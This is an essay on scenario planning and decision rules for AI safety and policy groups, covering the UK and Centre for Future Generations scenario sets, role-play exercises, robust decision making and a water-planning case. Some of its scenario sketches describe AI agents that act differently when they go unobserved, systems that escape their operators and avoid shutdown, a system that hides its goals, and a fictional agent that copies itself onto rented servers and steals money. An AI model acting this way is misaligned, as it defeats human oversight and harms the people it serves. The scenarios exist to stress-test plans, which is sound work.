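Like diplomats, safety groups can lack concrete scenarios. A group may know which of its assumptions are doubtful but not what its staff would do if two of them failed within a few months of each other. To find out, it has to set out a sequence of events, decide how governments and developers would react to each, and see where its plan stops making sense.

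### Why forecasts are not enough

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, begins its case for scenario planning with the poor record of AI forecasting. Experts disagree over timelines, and Metaculus users barely beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, although researchers found that Metaculus users did better on a different set of AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute later had superforecasters and specialists spend months debating the risk of extinction from AI, but the two groups' views did not converge.

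Forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened before, which they can't do for a technology without precedents. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures, which planners can do before forecasters agree.

Scenarios also show how uncertainties interact. Most safety planners would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment is easy, an early arrival might be better, because people would get the benefits sooner. Planners would miss this if they considered timelines and alignment separately.

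Convergence Analysis acknowledges a gap in the case for scenario planning. Most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely. They still need forecasts, but on narrower questions. For example, a group that finds its plan fails only if developers refuse access to their models can ask forecasters how likely that is, rather than when AGI will arrive.

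### Three ways to build scenarios

The two-axis matrix grew out of work at Shell. Planners name a decision and a date, list the factors that could affect the decision, and pick the two that are most important and most uncertain. They describe two opposite outcomes for each factor, which gives four combinations. For each combination, they write a short history of how the world got there from today.

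A scenario's account of how events unfold matters more than the grid of uncertainties behind it. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the early 1970s, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that his first scenarios were of little use to managers because they only combined the obvious uncertainties. His later scenarios, which he presented before the price shock of 1973, explained why oil-producing countries would soon have reasons to pump less.

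A team can fill in a two-by-two matrix in a day, and its four scenarios are easy to remember, so it suits a small group with one decision to make. Its weakness is that the team fixes every other uncertainty at a single value, often without noticing. If the axes are timelines and regulation, for example, the team may assume in all four scenarios that the United States and China stay at peace.

Morphological analysis can handle more factors. Planners list the factors and the possible values of each, then compare the values two at a time and strike out pairs whose values contradict each other. They drop every combination that contains a struck pair, sort the remaining combinations into groups, and write a story for each group.

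Checking pairs of factors takes much less work than checking every combination. Nine yes-or-no factors produce 2⁹, or 512, combinations but only 36 pairs. Each pair has four possible settings, so planners need to make 144 checks. Striking out one setting of one pair removes a quarter of all the combinations, or 128 of them, so a careless judgement about a pair can rule out a large share of the possible futures.

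With more factors, even this becomes difficult. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, whose factors gave 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield judged each factor mostly on its own, so they lost most of the interactions between factors. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. They reduced these to four scenarios by having a computer find clusters in experts' forecasts, so the scenarios are only as good as the forecasts. Morphological analysis is best for a government or research institute that has months to work and wants a set of scenarios many people can use.

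The third method is to write one detailed narrative. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the first few months, and several times discarded a finished draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, comments from more than 100 people, and separate research into computing power, timelines and security. They also added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off late in the story.

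A long narrative helps expose steps that nobody has thought through. A planner can write "governments cooperate" in one box of a matrix, but when writing a narrative has to say who calls the meeting and why the other side attends. However, a single path covers very little of what could happen. If a story has 20 steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story happening is about 12%. *AI 2027* is also an awkward model for planners because it was offered as a forecast and not just as a test for plans.

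### A worked example with eight combinations

Suppose a safety group is planning through 2029 and chooses three factors. Scaling either stalls or continues, with models improving at roughly their recent pace. Safety rules are either weak or strict, meaning independent officials in the United States can block a dangerous model and do so when necessary. Relations between the United States and China are either calm or in open conflict, with the talks on AI suspended.

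| Scaling | Safety rules | US-China relations | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Strict | Calm | Keeps it as "Licensed Growth" |
| Continues | Weak | Calm | Keeps it as "Promises Only" |
| Continues | Strict | Conflict | Removes it |
| Continues | Weak | Conflict | Keeps it as "Wartime Race" |
| Stalls | Strict | Calm | Merges it into "Quiet Years" |
| Stalls | Weak | Calm | Merges it into "Quiet Years" |
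| Stalls | Strict | Conflict | Removes it |
| Stalls | Weak | Conflict | Keeps it as "Blockade" |

The group removes both combinations of strict rules and conflict. In a war the government would probably control developers more tightly, but it would be unlikely to let independent officials block a model that the military wanted. This judgement could be wrong, so the group should write down the reason and reconsider it if Congress passes a law that covers military models.

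The group merges the two calm futures in which scaling stalls, because it would face much the same problems in both. Money and public attention would dry up, and officials with the power to block new models would rarely see one alarming enough to block. A group that worked on open-weight models might keep the two futures separate.

Planners should keep Wartime Race because the combination is possible. A war over Taiwan would cut off most new chips, but a conflict could begin with sabotage or a clash elsewhere and leave the factories running. Planners should remove a scenario for being contradictory, not just for being unlikely. British officials, for example, had a low estimate for the kind of pandemic that actually came.

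Here are two of the five as short scenarios.

**Promises Only.** Congress passes none of its AI bills in 2027, and Washington and Beijing keep renewing their trade truce. Developers honour the White House accord, but each hires an auditor that depends on it for other business. In 2028 the leading company hands most of its research to AI agents. It replaces its models every six weeks, but its auditor needs ten weeks to examine one. That autumn an internal team finds that the newest agents behave differently when they appear not to detect any monitoring. The company would lose its two-month lead if it paused, so the directors order closer monitoring and let the work continue. Nothing goes visibly wrong in 2029, but outsiders can't tell whether that means the agents are safe.

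**Blockade.** In early 2028 larger models stop bringing larger gains, and AI shares lose half their value. A collision at sea that summer leads China to stop and search ships bound for Taiwan. Within weeks chip deliveries almost stop, and Washington and Beijing no longer answer each other on the AI incident channel. The US government takes over part of the largest data centres for defence work and exempts them from state safety laws. Developers cut staff who do not work on military contracts, including many safety researchers, while donors with AI shares postpone their grants. By the time an American military system misidentifies a Chinese rescue vessel as a warship in 2029, the officials who had discussed such accidents with Beijing have all moved to other jobs.

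### The UK government's five scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, is a set of scenarios for use across government. The office built its first set in 2023 using workshops and morphological analysis. It chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations, and cut these to 13 by removing those that made no sense. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

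For the June 2026 edition, the office rewrote the scenarios and made job losses a separate uncertainty from adoption, bringing the total to six. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scores are relative to what seems plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much more capable than in 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
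|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after an investment slump in 2028, and AI remains mostly an assistant. In Open Frontier, a conflict that disrupts chip supplies causes the same slowdown, but freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best closed ones. Criminals and states use the downloadable models to automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and some AI systems escape their operators and avoid shutdown.

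In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. Earlier accidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate and only half of the workers lost to mass layoffs find new jobs. In Take-Off, AI surpasses experts at nearly all mental work from 2029. The leading system has acquired goals its developers did not intend, hides them, and controls critical systems.

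Open Frontier is probably the most useful of the five scenarios for safety planners. It scores lowest on capability and second-lowest on security, so it is a good test for any plan that assumes risk will ease if AI progress stalls.

The office gives no probabilities and leaves out the effects of anything the UK government might do, so that departments can add their own policies. It acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will be more widely used, although distrust or legal barriers could prevent this. The 2023 set had a different gap. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* "deliberately avoided" largely benign futures, and Augmented Growth is partly a correction for that.

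The scenarios have other gaps that matter for AI safety. The slowdowns come after 2028 and the take-off comes in 2029, so no scenario tests a plan against a shock in 2027. The only scenario with a 5 for capability has a 1 for security, so a planner cannot use the set to work out what would remain to be done if AI took off and alignment worked. In that case, the main danger might be a small group using obedient AI to seize power.

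### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used morphological analysis with more factors. It began with 25 and kept nine that seemed important for decisions and reasonably independent of one another. The nine included whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether anyone has an alignment method that works on systems too advanced for people to check, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits. Each factor was a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations.

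The researchers struck out pairs and triplets, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and sent drafts to 20 experts from outside the AI industry. The first draft assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also plausible, so the researchers wrote both.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents a final set of five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios vary along two rough axes, how fast AI progresses and whether one dominant developer or many competing ones build the most advanced systems.

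| Scenario | What happens | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Good training data runs out and larger models disappoint | *A Bright Winter*: cheap local AI spreads and people adapt. *Decentralised Mayhem*: hackers strip the safeguards from an open model |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | *The Agent Economy*: AI workers drive growth at workers' expense. *Silicon Blackmail*: companies threaten to withdraw their services and defeat regulation |
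| Diplomacy | A rogue AI incident brings governments together | *Licensed Utopia*: a treaty lets a few licensed companies build advanced AI. *Unstable Pause*: limits on releases give way to rivalry |
| Arms Race | The United States and China run secret state-backed projects | *Hot War*: a standoff becomes a war. *Multipolar World*: rival blocs reach a fragile balance |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research | *The Cognitive Revolution*: AI brings abundance and takes a large part in government. *Loss of Control*: AI only pretends to serve people |

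The endings make the set more useful than five labels alone because they show that the same early events can lead to very different outcomes. A planner who saw progress slow would still have to prepare for both a bright winter and a wave of automated hacking.

The Centre gives no probabilities and leaves out most effects on daily life and on particular industries. It also left out some futures it considered plausible. For example, it dropped worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse mattered more for policy. That is reasonable for a warning, but anyone deciding whether to restrict open models needs to see a scenario in which restricting them would be a mistake.

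Another exclusion may have removed more than the researchers intended. They ruled out scenarios that combine a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of everyone else, with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. These two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American. But the Centre defines a narrow lead as less than one year, which, read literally, includes no lead at all. The rule therefore also excludes a world in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead, and no such world appears in the summaries of the five scenarios.

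The Centre stopped incorporating new developments into the scenarios in April 2025, and events have since tested parts of them. In The Plateau, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. This did not happen, so a planner should move the stall to a later year and keep the rest of the scenario.

Diplomacy is a more interesting comparison. In late 2027 a fictional AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000. Within weeks the US president asks companies to pause deployment, and a summit soon agrees to fund joint safety research. The real attack on Hugging Face happened more than a year before Nova's fictional escape. By early December 2026, it had led to bills but no federal law. One incident can't establish how governments respond to warnings, but this one is evidence against plans in which a small disaster quickly leads to a pause.

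### Walking a policy through events

Once planners have a set of scenarios, they can try a plan in each. The Government Office for Science recommends asking how a team would meet its objectives in each scenario, where the plan would fail, and which changes would help in several scenarios. It also suggests adding shocks, such as the discovery that a safety test everyone trusted does not work. Teams can also describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to decide what must happen each year to reach it.

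A group might want to open an independent laboratory for testing frontier models in 2028, with money from AI investors and access that developers grant voluntarily. It would face different problems in each of the five scenarios from the worked example.

| Scenario | What happens to the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Licensed Growth | It has plenty of work, but the government hires away its staff |
| Promises Only | Developers cut off access after the first embarrassing result |
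| Wartime Race | The most capable models are secret and its staff lack security clearances |
| Quiet Years | Developers cooperate, but donors lose interest |
| Blockade | It loses both its access and its money |

The group loses access in three scenarios and funding in two. Without knowing which scenario will happen, it could negotiate contracts for guaranteed access before publishing anything, get a few people cleared for secret work, and keep a year's costs in cash.

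Scenario scrutiny examines a single future in more detail. Turner and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, ask anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. If a country in the story would gain by breaking an agreement but keeps it for no given reason, the good outcome depends on luck.

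They describe several weaknesses that trying a plan against a scenario can reveal. A call for "democratic" development of AGI may have no content once its supporter has to say who does what. A plan to retrain workers may assume that AI, like past technologies, will leave people other jobs to move to. Strategists who want to beat China to AGI often don't know what the United States would do with a one-year lead.

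While writing the AI Futures Project scenario that became *AI 2040: Plan A*, they wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI became superhuman at coding, but realised that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, many of which did not exist yet. So they went back and added a crash programme to develop these, and moved this work up their own list of priorities.

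Turner and Kokotajlo also apply the method to laws that make developers pay for harm. In their example, a company has a powerful AI system that it may not be able to control, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to stop the company from continuing, since nobody may be able to enforce a judgement if the company loses control of the system. They accept that liability could still help against ordinary misuse or as part of a larger package, and that a policy can do well in one scenario and still be a bad idea.

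The SAFE AI Act is a good plan to test this way. If one event in Promises Only changes, so that Congress passes the bill in September 2027, most of its measures start in March 2029, several months after the internal team notices the agents' strange behaviour. The Commerce Secretary already has emergency powers to block the model, but has to learn about the problem first. An early duty to report such findings, with protection for employees who speak up, would fix this weakness more easily than trying to start the whole law earlier.

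Planners can also make the test too easy by choosing convenient scenarios. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the government's five scenarios, taking advanced AI as given and leaving out Slow Burn and Open Frontier. The three suit the department's question, which was how the health system would cope with capable AI. But they do not test whether hospitals would waste money preparing for AI that arrived late, or how hospitals would handle attacks that used widely available models. The published case study describes the department's interviews in detail but does not name any policy the department changed.

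### Exercises with players

Someone writing a scenario alone decides what every character does, but in an exercise, other people play the rivals and make their own choices.

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Teams play leading AI companies and governments, including those of the United States and China. In each round they decide, partly in secret, what to research, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games run over four years.

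They found that racing tended to make the situation unstable, and that good outcomes almost always needed cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them, which should probably worry a safety group whose plan ends with the signing of a treaty. Theft of AI technology and sudden crises could completely change the course of a game.

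The evidence is limited, however, because it comes from the facilitators' observations and not from a controlled study. The facilitators also helped design the game, so the dangers players discovered may have been built into its rules. And players don't have to answer to voters and generals, as a real president would after giving up a lead.

RAND's crisis games cover a few days instead of several years. In one, Robot Insurgency, players act as senior US officials during a wave of cyberattacks, without knowing whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI system outside human control is responsible. Their response depended heavily on which they suspected. This supports Paul Triolo's suggestion to staff the US-China incident channel with technical people, since officials who cannot identify the attacker may retaliate against a country under the same attack.

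Governments have begun to run exercises as well. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a one-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants came from government, universities and business. The organisers urged governments to start work immediately on the most difficult scenarios, but called their findings preliminary. An exercise this short can show officials that they lack a plan, but developing one takes longer.

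There is some experimental evidence that role-playing helps people predict what others will do. Kesten Green, in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and asked how they would end. People who read the description and used their own judgement were right 28% of the time. When participants acted out the conflict, the result matched reality 64% of the time. Most of the role-players were students, so the benefit did not come from expertise. But each conflict was fairly small and had a short list of possible outcomes. Nobody knows whether the result extends to a race between superpowers.

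### Whether scenarios improve decisions

A good story can make people worse at judging probabilities. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, because an invasion is only one way for a break to come about. But the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the break alone (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983), because the invasion gave people a reason to believe in the break.

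Imagining several scenarios can also distort probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking political experts to imagine many ways events might unfold, such as the break-up of Canada. Afterwards they gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest in open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters. They found each new story plausible but did not lower their estimates for the others.

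Other experiments are more encouraging. People often choose differently when someone describes the same options as losses instead of gains. Meissner and Wulf found in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013) that management students who went through a full scenario process were less prone to this error. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) ran three field experiments with experts judging long-term investments. Scenarios did not consistently make the experts more or less confident. An expert's opinion of an investment rose or fell with how well it did in the scenario at hand, but experts who used several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments.

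That preference is roughly what a planner under deep uncertainty should want. The same study also shows how easily the choice of scenario can steer a decision, because someone who wants a project approved only has to present the future in which it succeeds.

Evidence from real organisations is weaker. Rohrbeck and Kum's *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018) found that European companies whose foresight matched their needs in 2008 were more profitable seven years later and had grown more in value. But well-run companies may be better at both foresight and making money. The story of Shell and the oil shock has a similar problem, since it is famous partly because it turned out well.

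The experiments suggest some easy precautions. Planners can write down their probabilities before they read or write any scenario, and check that the figures for competing outcomes add up to 100%. They can describe hopeful and frightening scenarios in equal detail, so that neither seems more likely just because it is more vivid. It also helps if someone other than whoever wrote the plan chooses the scenarios.

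The main claims about scenarios remain untested for AI. No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of AI policy teams given scenarios with those of teams given the same facts without them. British departments have used the government's scenarios widely, but this does not show that their policies improved. Nobody knows how quickly AI scenarios go out of date. The UK government wrote its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025, when some of the plans it could have been used to test were already in force.

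More than 50 years of scenario planning have not settled whether it improves decisions, but a department could begin to fill this gap with little effort. Before its next scenario workshop, it could ask each official to record a preferred option and the reasons for it, then ask again afterwards and a year later. If nobody's choice changes, or the changes look no better after a year, the department will have some evidence that the workshop did not improve its officials' choices.

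## Choosing a strategy when probabilities are disputed

When a safety group tests its options against several scenarios, it often finds that different options do best in different scenarios. The group then needs a decision rule, a way of turning those results into a choice. Different rules can lead to different choices from the same results, and people disagree most about which rule to use when they can't agree on the probabilities.

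### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose a group has one large grant and three ways to spend it. It can back a careful developer, seek a treaty between the United States and China, or build general capacity by training auditors and officials who would be useful almost anywhere. The scores below are invented and run from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for the best outcome the group can imagine.

| Strategy | Fast scaling, cooperative politics | Fast scaling, hostile politics | Scaling stalls |
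|---|---|---|---|
| Back a careful developer | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Seek a treaty | 90 | 5 | 40 |
| Build general capacity | 65 | 35 | 50 |

In the formulas, u(a, s) is the score of strategy a in scenario s, and p(s) is the probability of that scenario.

The expected value of a strategy is its probability-weighted average score across the scenarios: EV(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s). If the group gives the three scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the treaty has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 54.5. Capacity gets 53 and the developer 49, so the group should seek the treaty.

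Maximin needs no probabilities. The group finds each strategy's worst score, min u(a, s), and picks the strategy whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 20 for the developer, 5 for the treaty and 35 for capacity, so the group builds capacity. The rule is so cautious that a strategy scoring 34 in one scenario and 100 in the other two would still lose to capacity.

Under minimax regret, the group picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. A strategy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score available there, or r(a, s) = max u(b, s) − u(a, s), where the maximum is over all available strategies b. The best scores in the three scenarios are 90, 50 and 50. Building capacity falls short of them by 25, 15 and 0, so its largest regret is 25. The largest regret is 30 for the developer strategy and 45 for the treaty strategy, so the group again builds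 capacity.

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. In the simplest form, the group sets a pass mark t and picks the strategy with the largest N(a), the number of scenarios in which u(a, s) ≥ t. At a pass mark of 35, only capacity passes in every scenario. Even a small change can matter, because at 36 all three strategies pass in two scenarios and the rule can't choose between them. At 50, capacity and the developer tie with two passes each.

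The rules also require different information from the scores. For maximin or a fixed pass mark, the group only has to rank the outcomes and decide which are good enough. Expected value and regret also depend on the differences between scores, so anyone using them here has to assume that going from 5 to 35 is worth exactly as much as going from 60 to 90, which few safety groups could defend.

### How much agreement the group needs

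Disputes about probability matter only when they change the choice. If the chance of a stall is held at 20%, the treaty has a higher expected value than capacity only when the chance of the cooperative scenario is above about 47%. When that chance is below 30%, backing the developer has the highest expected value.

Seeking the treaty is the better strategy if the chance of cooperation is above about 47%, so the group can ask its forecasters only whether the chance is higher than that. Members who put it at 55% and 75% should both seek the treaty, even though their estimates are far apart. Members who put it at 45% and 50% would choose different strategies, but neither would lose much by giving way, since at 50% the treaty is only 1.5 points ahead.

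This doesn't help if members cannot rule out any value between 0% and 80%, because each of the three strategies is best somewhere in that range. One response is to allow any strategy that is best on some reasonable set of probabilities, but then the group may choose any of the three. Another is to compare the strategies by their expected values on the probabilities least favourable to each. The group would then back the developer, because the expected value of doing so never falls below 44, but that choice would rest entirely on the extreme case in which cooperation has no chance.

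### An option that nobody chooses

A fourth option is to spend the whole grant on protecting models and data centres from foreign attack. It scores 20 in the cooperative scenario, 95 in the hostile one and 10 if scaling stalls. Its expected value is 40.5, the lowest of the four options, and the group would not choose it under any of the four rules.

| Strategy | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with four options |
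|---|---|---|
| Back a careful developer | 30 | 45 |
| Seek a treaty | 45 | 90 |
| Build general capacity | 25 | 60 |
| Protect against attack | – | 70 |

The new option raises the best score in the hostile scenario from 50 to 95, so the other three all have higher regret there. Capacity's maximum regret rises more than the developer's, and a group that uses minimax regret now switches from capacity to the developer, even though it has learned nothing new about either. Critics object that a choice between two strategies shouldn't depend on a third that nobody wants. This dependence also makes the rule easy to manipulate, since a member who favours the developer can get it chosen by proposing an option they would never support.

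*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) compares this with the spoiler effect in elections, in which a new candidate loses but changes which of the others wins. A rule avoids the effect if a winning option still wins after any other option is removed. Expected value, maximin and robust satisficing with a fixed pass mark all meet this condition.

Robust satisficing does not avoid the effect if the group defines "good enough" as low regret, as its supporters at RAND usually do. Suppose an option passes in a scenario if its regret there is at most 25. With three options, only capacity passes in every scenario. When the fourth option is added, capacity and the treaty tie with two passes each.

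Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who set out the RAND method in 2003, defended using regret because they wanted decision-makers to avoid choices that would look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. The fourth option does show that the group could have achieved far more in a hostile world, and its donors might ask why it hadn't. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding spoilers matters much more than this concern.

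They also argue that regret can fail to register a catastrophe. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but regret would be zero because no available option would have done better. A group whose main aim is to prevent disaster should therefore judge outcomes against a fixed standard.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

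Robust Decision Making, which RAND developed around 2000, uses a computer to test strategies in far more futures than people could write by hand. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains that the computing is meant to improve decisions, not to make better predictions. In a 2000 climate study, for example, Robalino and Lempert used the method to examine whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon. Mogensen and Thorstad describe the study in detail.

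Planners begin by listing the uncertainties they can't control, the actions they can take, how those actions lead to results, and how they will measure success. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of both. Their model simulated many energy users with different preferences, whose choices changed the economy and so affected one another's later choices.

Next they simulate many futures, giving each uncertain input a plausible range instead of a single estimate. Robalino and Lempert, for example, let the effect of energy costs on economic growth range from 0 to 0.1. There were too many combinations to run them all, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 to represent the rest. They then varied only the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and recorded the regret of each policy in each future.

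The third step is to find the conditions in which a strategy fails. An algorithm searches the bad results for a few simple conditions they share. In the climate study, the combined policy could do better than a tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and if the new technologies either became much cheaper at scale or spread as people learned from using them. The study also mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of these economic conditions. The combined policy was better if both were at least moderately likely. As with the 47% threshold, readers who disagree about the probabilities can still use the map.

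Finally, planners revise the strategy and test it again, including in futures they had left out. In the invented example, the treaty fails in the hostile scenario, so the group might set aside part of the grant for security. This lowers the treaty's score in the cooperative scenario from 90 to 80 but raises it in the hostile one from 5 to 30. Its expected value rises from 54.5 to 57, and it now beats capacity whenever the cooperative scenario is more than 30% likely, down from 47%. It still scores below a pass mark of 35 in the hostile scenario, so a cautious group would have to revise it again.

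Even here, the option with the smallest maximum regret depends on which other options are listed. If the group adds the revised treaty to the original three options, the revised treaty's maximum regret is 20, the lowest of the four. If the group then removes the original treaty as out of date, capacity has the lowest maximum regret, at 15.

### Lima's water plan

Lima is the second-largest desert city in the world and gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year. Its water company, SEDAPAL, had a master plan to build 12 large projects by 2040 for $2.3 billion, and was considering two more for $400 million. The 14 projects included reservoirs, desalination plants and tunnels to bring water from other river basins. SEDAPAL had based the plan on the city's recent growth and past climate, although two-thirds of the glaciers that feed Lima's main river had already disappeared and rainfall in the mountains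 could rise or fall.

*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) tested the plan against many combinations of future demand and river flow, without assigning probabilities to any of them. It found that SEDAPAL did not need every project and could save 25% of the cost, more than $600 million, but that the planned projects would not secure the supply in every future even if SEDAPAL built them all. A single forecast would have hidden that the original plan was too expensive in some futures and inadequate in others.

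SEDAPAL got a list of projects that would be useful in any future, conditions to monitor, and further projects to build only if those conditions arose. According to Kalra and colleagues, the analysis also helped SEDAPAL win over the agencies that controlled its budget, and shifted its attention towards pricing and reducing demand. The researchers had not tested those measures, because SEDAPAL was studying them separately.

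This is good evidence that the method can change a large plan, but weaker evidence that the new plan is better. The team that did the analysis also estimated the saving, and it will take decades to find out whether Lima has enough water.

### What a model for AI governance would need

Nobody seems to have built a comparable model for AI governance. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the field's most underused tools and recommends it as a way to reveal a rule's side effects before the rule takes effect. Two proposals explain how such simulations might work.

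*Rebooting AI Governance*, the earlier of the two, recommends a model in which simulated companies, regulators, citizens and AI systems each follow their own rules and react to one another. It advises against borrowing a standard economic model, because many of these assume that people foresee the future perfectly, while a sudden jump in AI ability could surprise or panic them. The uncertainties would include anything the rest of the model does not determine. The actions would have to be specific and within the power of whoever takes the advice, such as funding for safety research or transparency rules.

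The computer would first search for futures in which things go badly. For each one, it would look for combinations of actions that could not be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. It would then test those combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. Officials would see the trade-offs between the resulting options, but would still have to choose between them.

In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, Drescher (2026) calls for models that also help with much smaller decisions. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan, a think tank might have two days to take a prepared policy to officials it already knew in Washington, and might need a different version for each party.

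The cheapest version of Drescher's proposal is free software that think tanks adapt for themselves. A consultancy that adapted it for each client would cost more, but would help groups without programmers. Either would need a founder who understands both AI governance and computer modelling. General software for this kind of analysis already exists, so finding think tanks with time to use the new software may be harder than building it.

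Drescher also points out a risk that safety groups might overlook. Think tanks now make different plans, partly because they don't talk to one another much, so a shock that ruins one plan may leave another intact. If they all used the same model, they could all miss the same danger. A second risk is that AI companies could run a public model to predict what their critics would do. Drescher thinks the benefits of a shared model outweigh the first risk and that it is too early to worry about the second.

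The relations between actions and results would be the hardest part to build. Lima's engineers have river records and know how much water a tunnel can carry. Modellers have no similar evidence on how a president would respond if an AI agent shut down a hospital, or how far a developer would cut corners to protect a two-month lead. If the model gets such a reaction wrong, all 50,000 runs will repeat the mistake. Modellers can reduce the problem by giving each reaction a wide range or building several rival models, but the results may then vary too much to support one policy over another.

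A narrow model therefore seems a better place to start. For example, it could estimate how many trained auditors the signatories of the White House accord would need if developers released models twice as often. Most of the inputs would be countable, such as staff, weeks per audit and releases per year. The model would leave out war and loss of control, but a funder could use it to find out within a few months whether a training programme would be large enough.

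### Whether robust satisficing relies on hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad worry that robust satisficing relies on probabilities, even though its supporters often recommend it because nobody knows them. A planner has to decide how much each future counts before saying that one strategy does well enough in more futures than another.

In the invented table, capacity and the developer tie at a pass mark of 50, with two passes each. If the group splits "scaling stalls" into an early stall and a late one, with the same scores in both, capacity passes in three scenarios out of four and wins. If it splits the hostile scenario instead, the developer wins. Counting scenarios amounts to treating them as equally likely, so whoever divides up the future sets the probabilities. An early paper on robust planning, published in 1972, openly accepted this. Computing thousands of futures does not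 remove the problem, because the sampling method determines how many fall into each region.

Planners can count the sets of probabilities under which a strategy has an acceptable expected value, instead of counting scenarios. But if they give equal weight to every chance of cooperation from 0% to 80%, the average is 40%, and a critic can say that the planners believe the chance is 40% after all. At 40%, the expected values are 46 for the treaty, 50 for capacity and 48 for the developer, so the planners could have used expected value from the start.

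Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer, based on some philosophers' view that when evidence is vague, a rational person's opinion should be vague too. On this view, no single figure in the range is correct, so the weights do not measure how likely each figure is to be correct. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this will persuade everyone. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that there is a correct figure to find. The answer also fails if planners count scenarios, because exactly one scenario will come true.

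Their more positive argument for using a pass mark treats each reasonable set of probabilities as a voter. Under a rule Martin Starr proposed in 1966, each voter casts one vote for its favourite strategy. In the invented example, the treaty wins with 41% of the range, ahead of the developer with 37.5% and capacity with 22%. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter supports every strategy it finds acceptable. If "acceptable" means an expected value of at least 50, capacity wins with 50% of the range, ahead of the treaty with 44% and the developer with 25%.

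Approval voting works better when similar options compete. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixed climate policy of taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If someone offers two versions of the mixed policy, its supporters may split evenly, with 30% for each, and the tax wins on first choices although most voters oppose it. With approval voting, most of those supporters would approve both versions. This advantage matters because planners can divide almost any policy into versions. But the result still depends on the expected value chosen as the minimum for approval. If that minimum falls from 50 to 45, the developer wins with 87.5% of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that other voting methods might do better than either.

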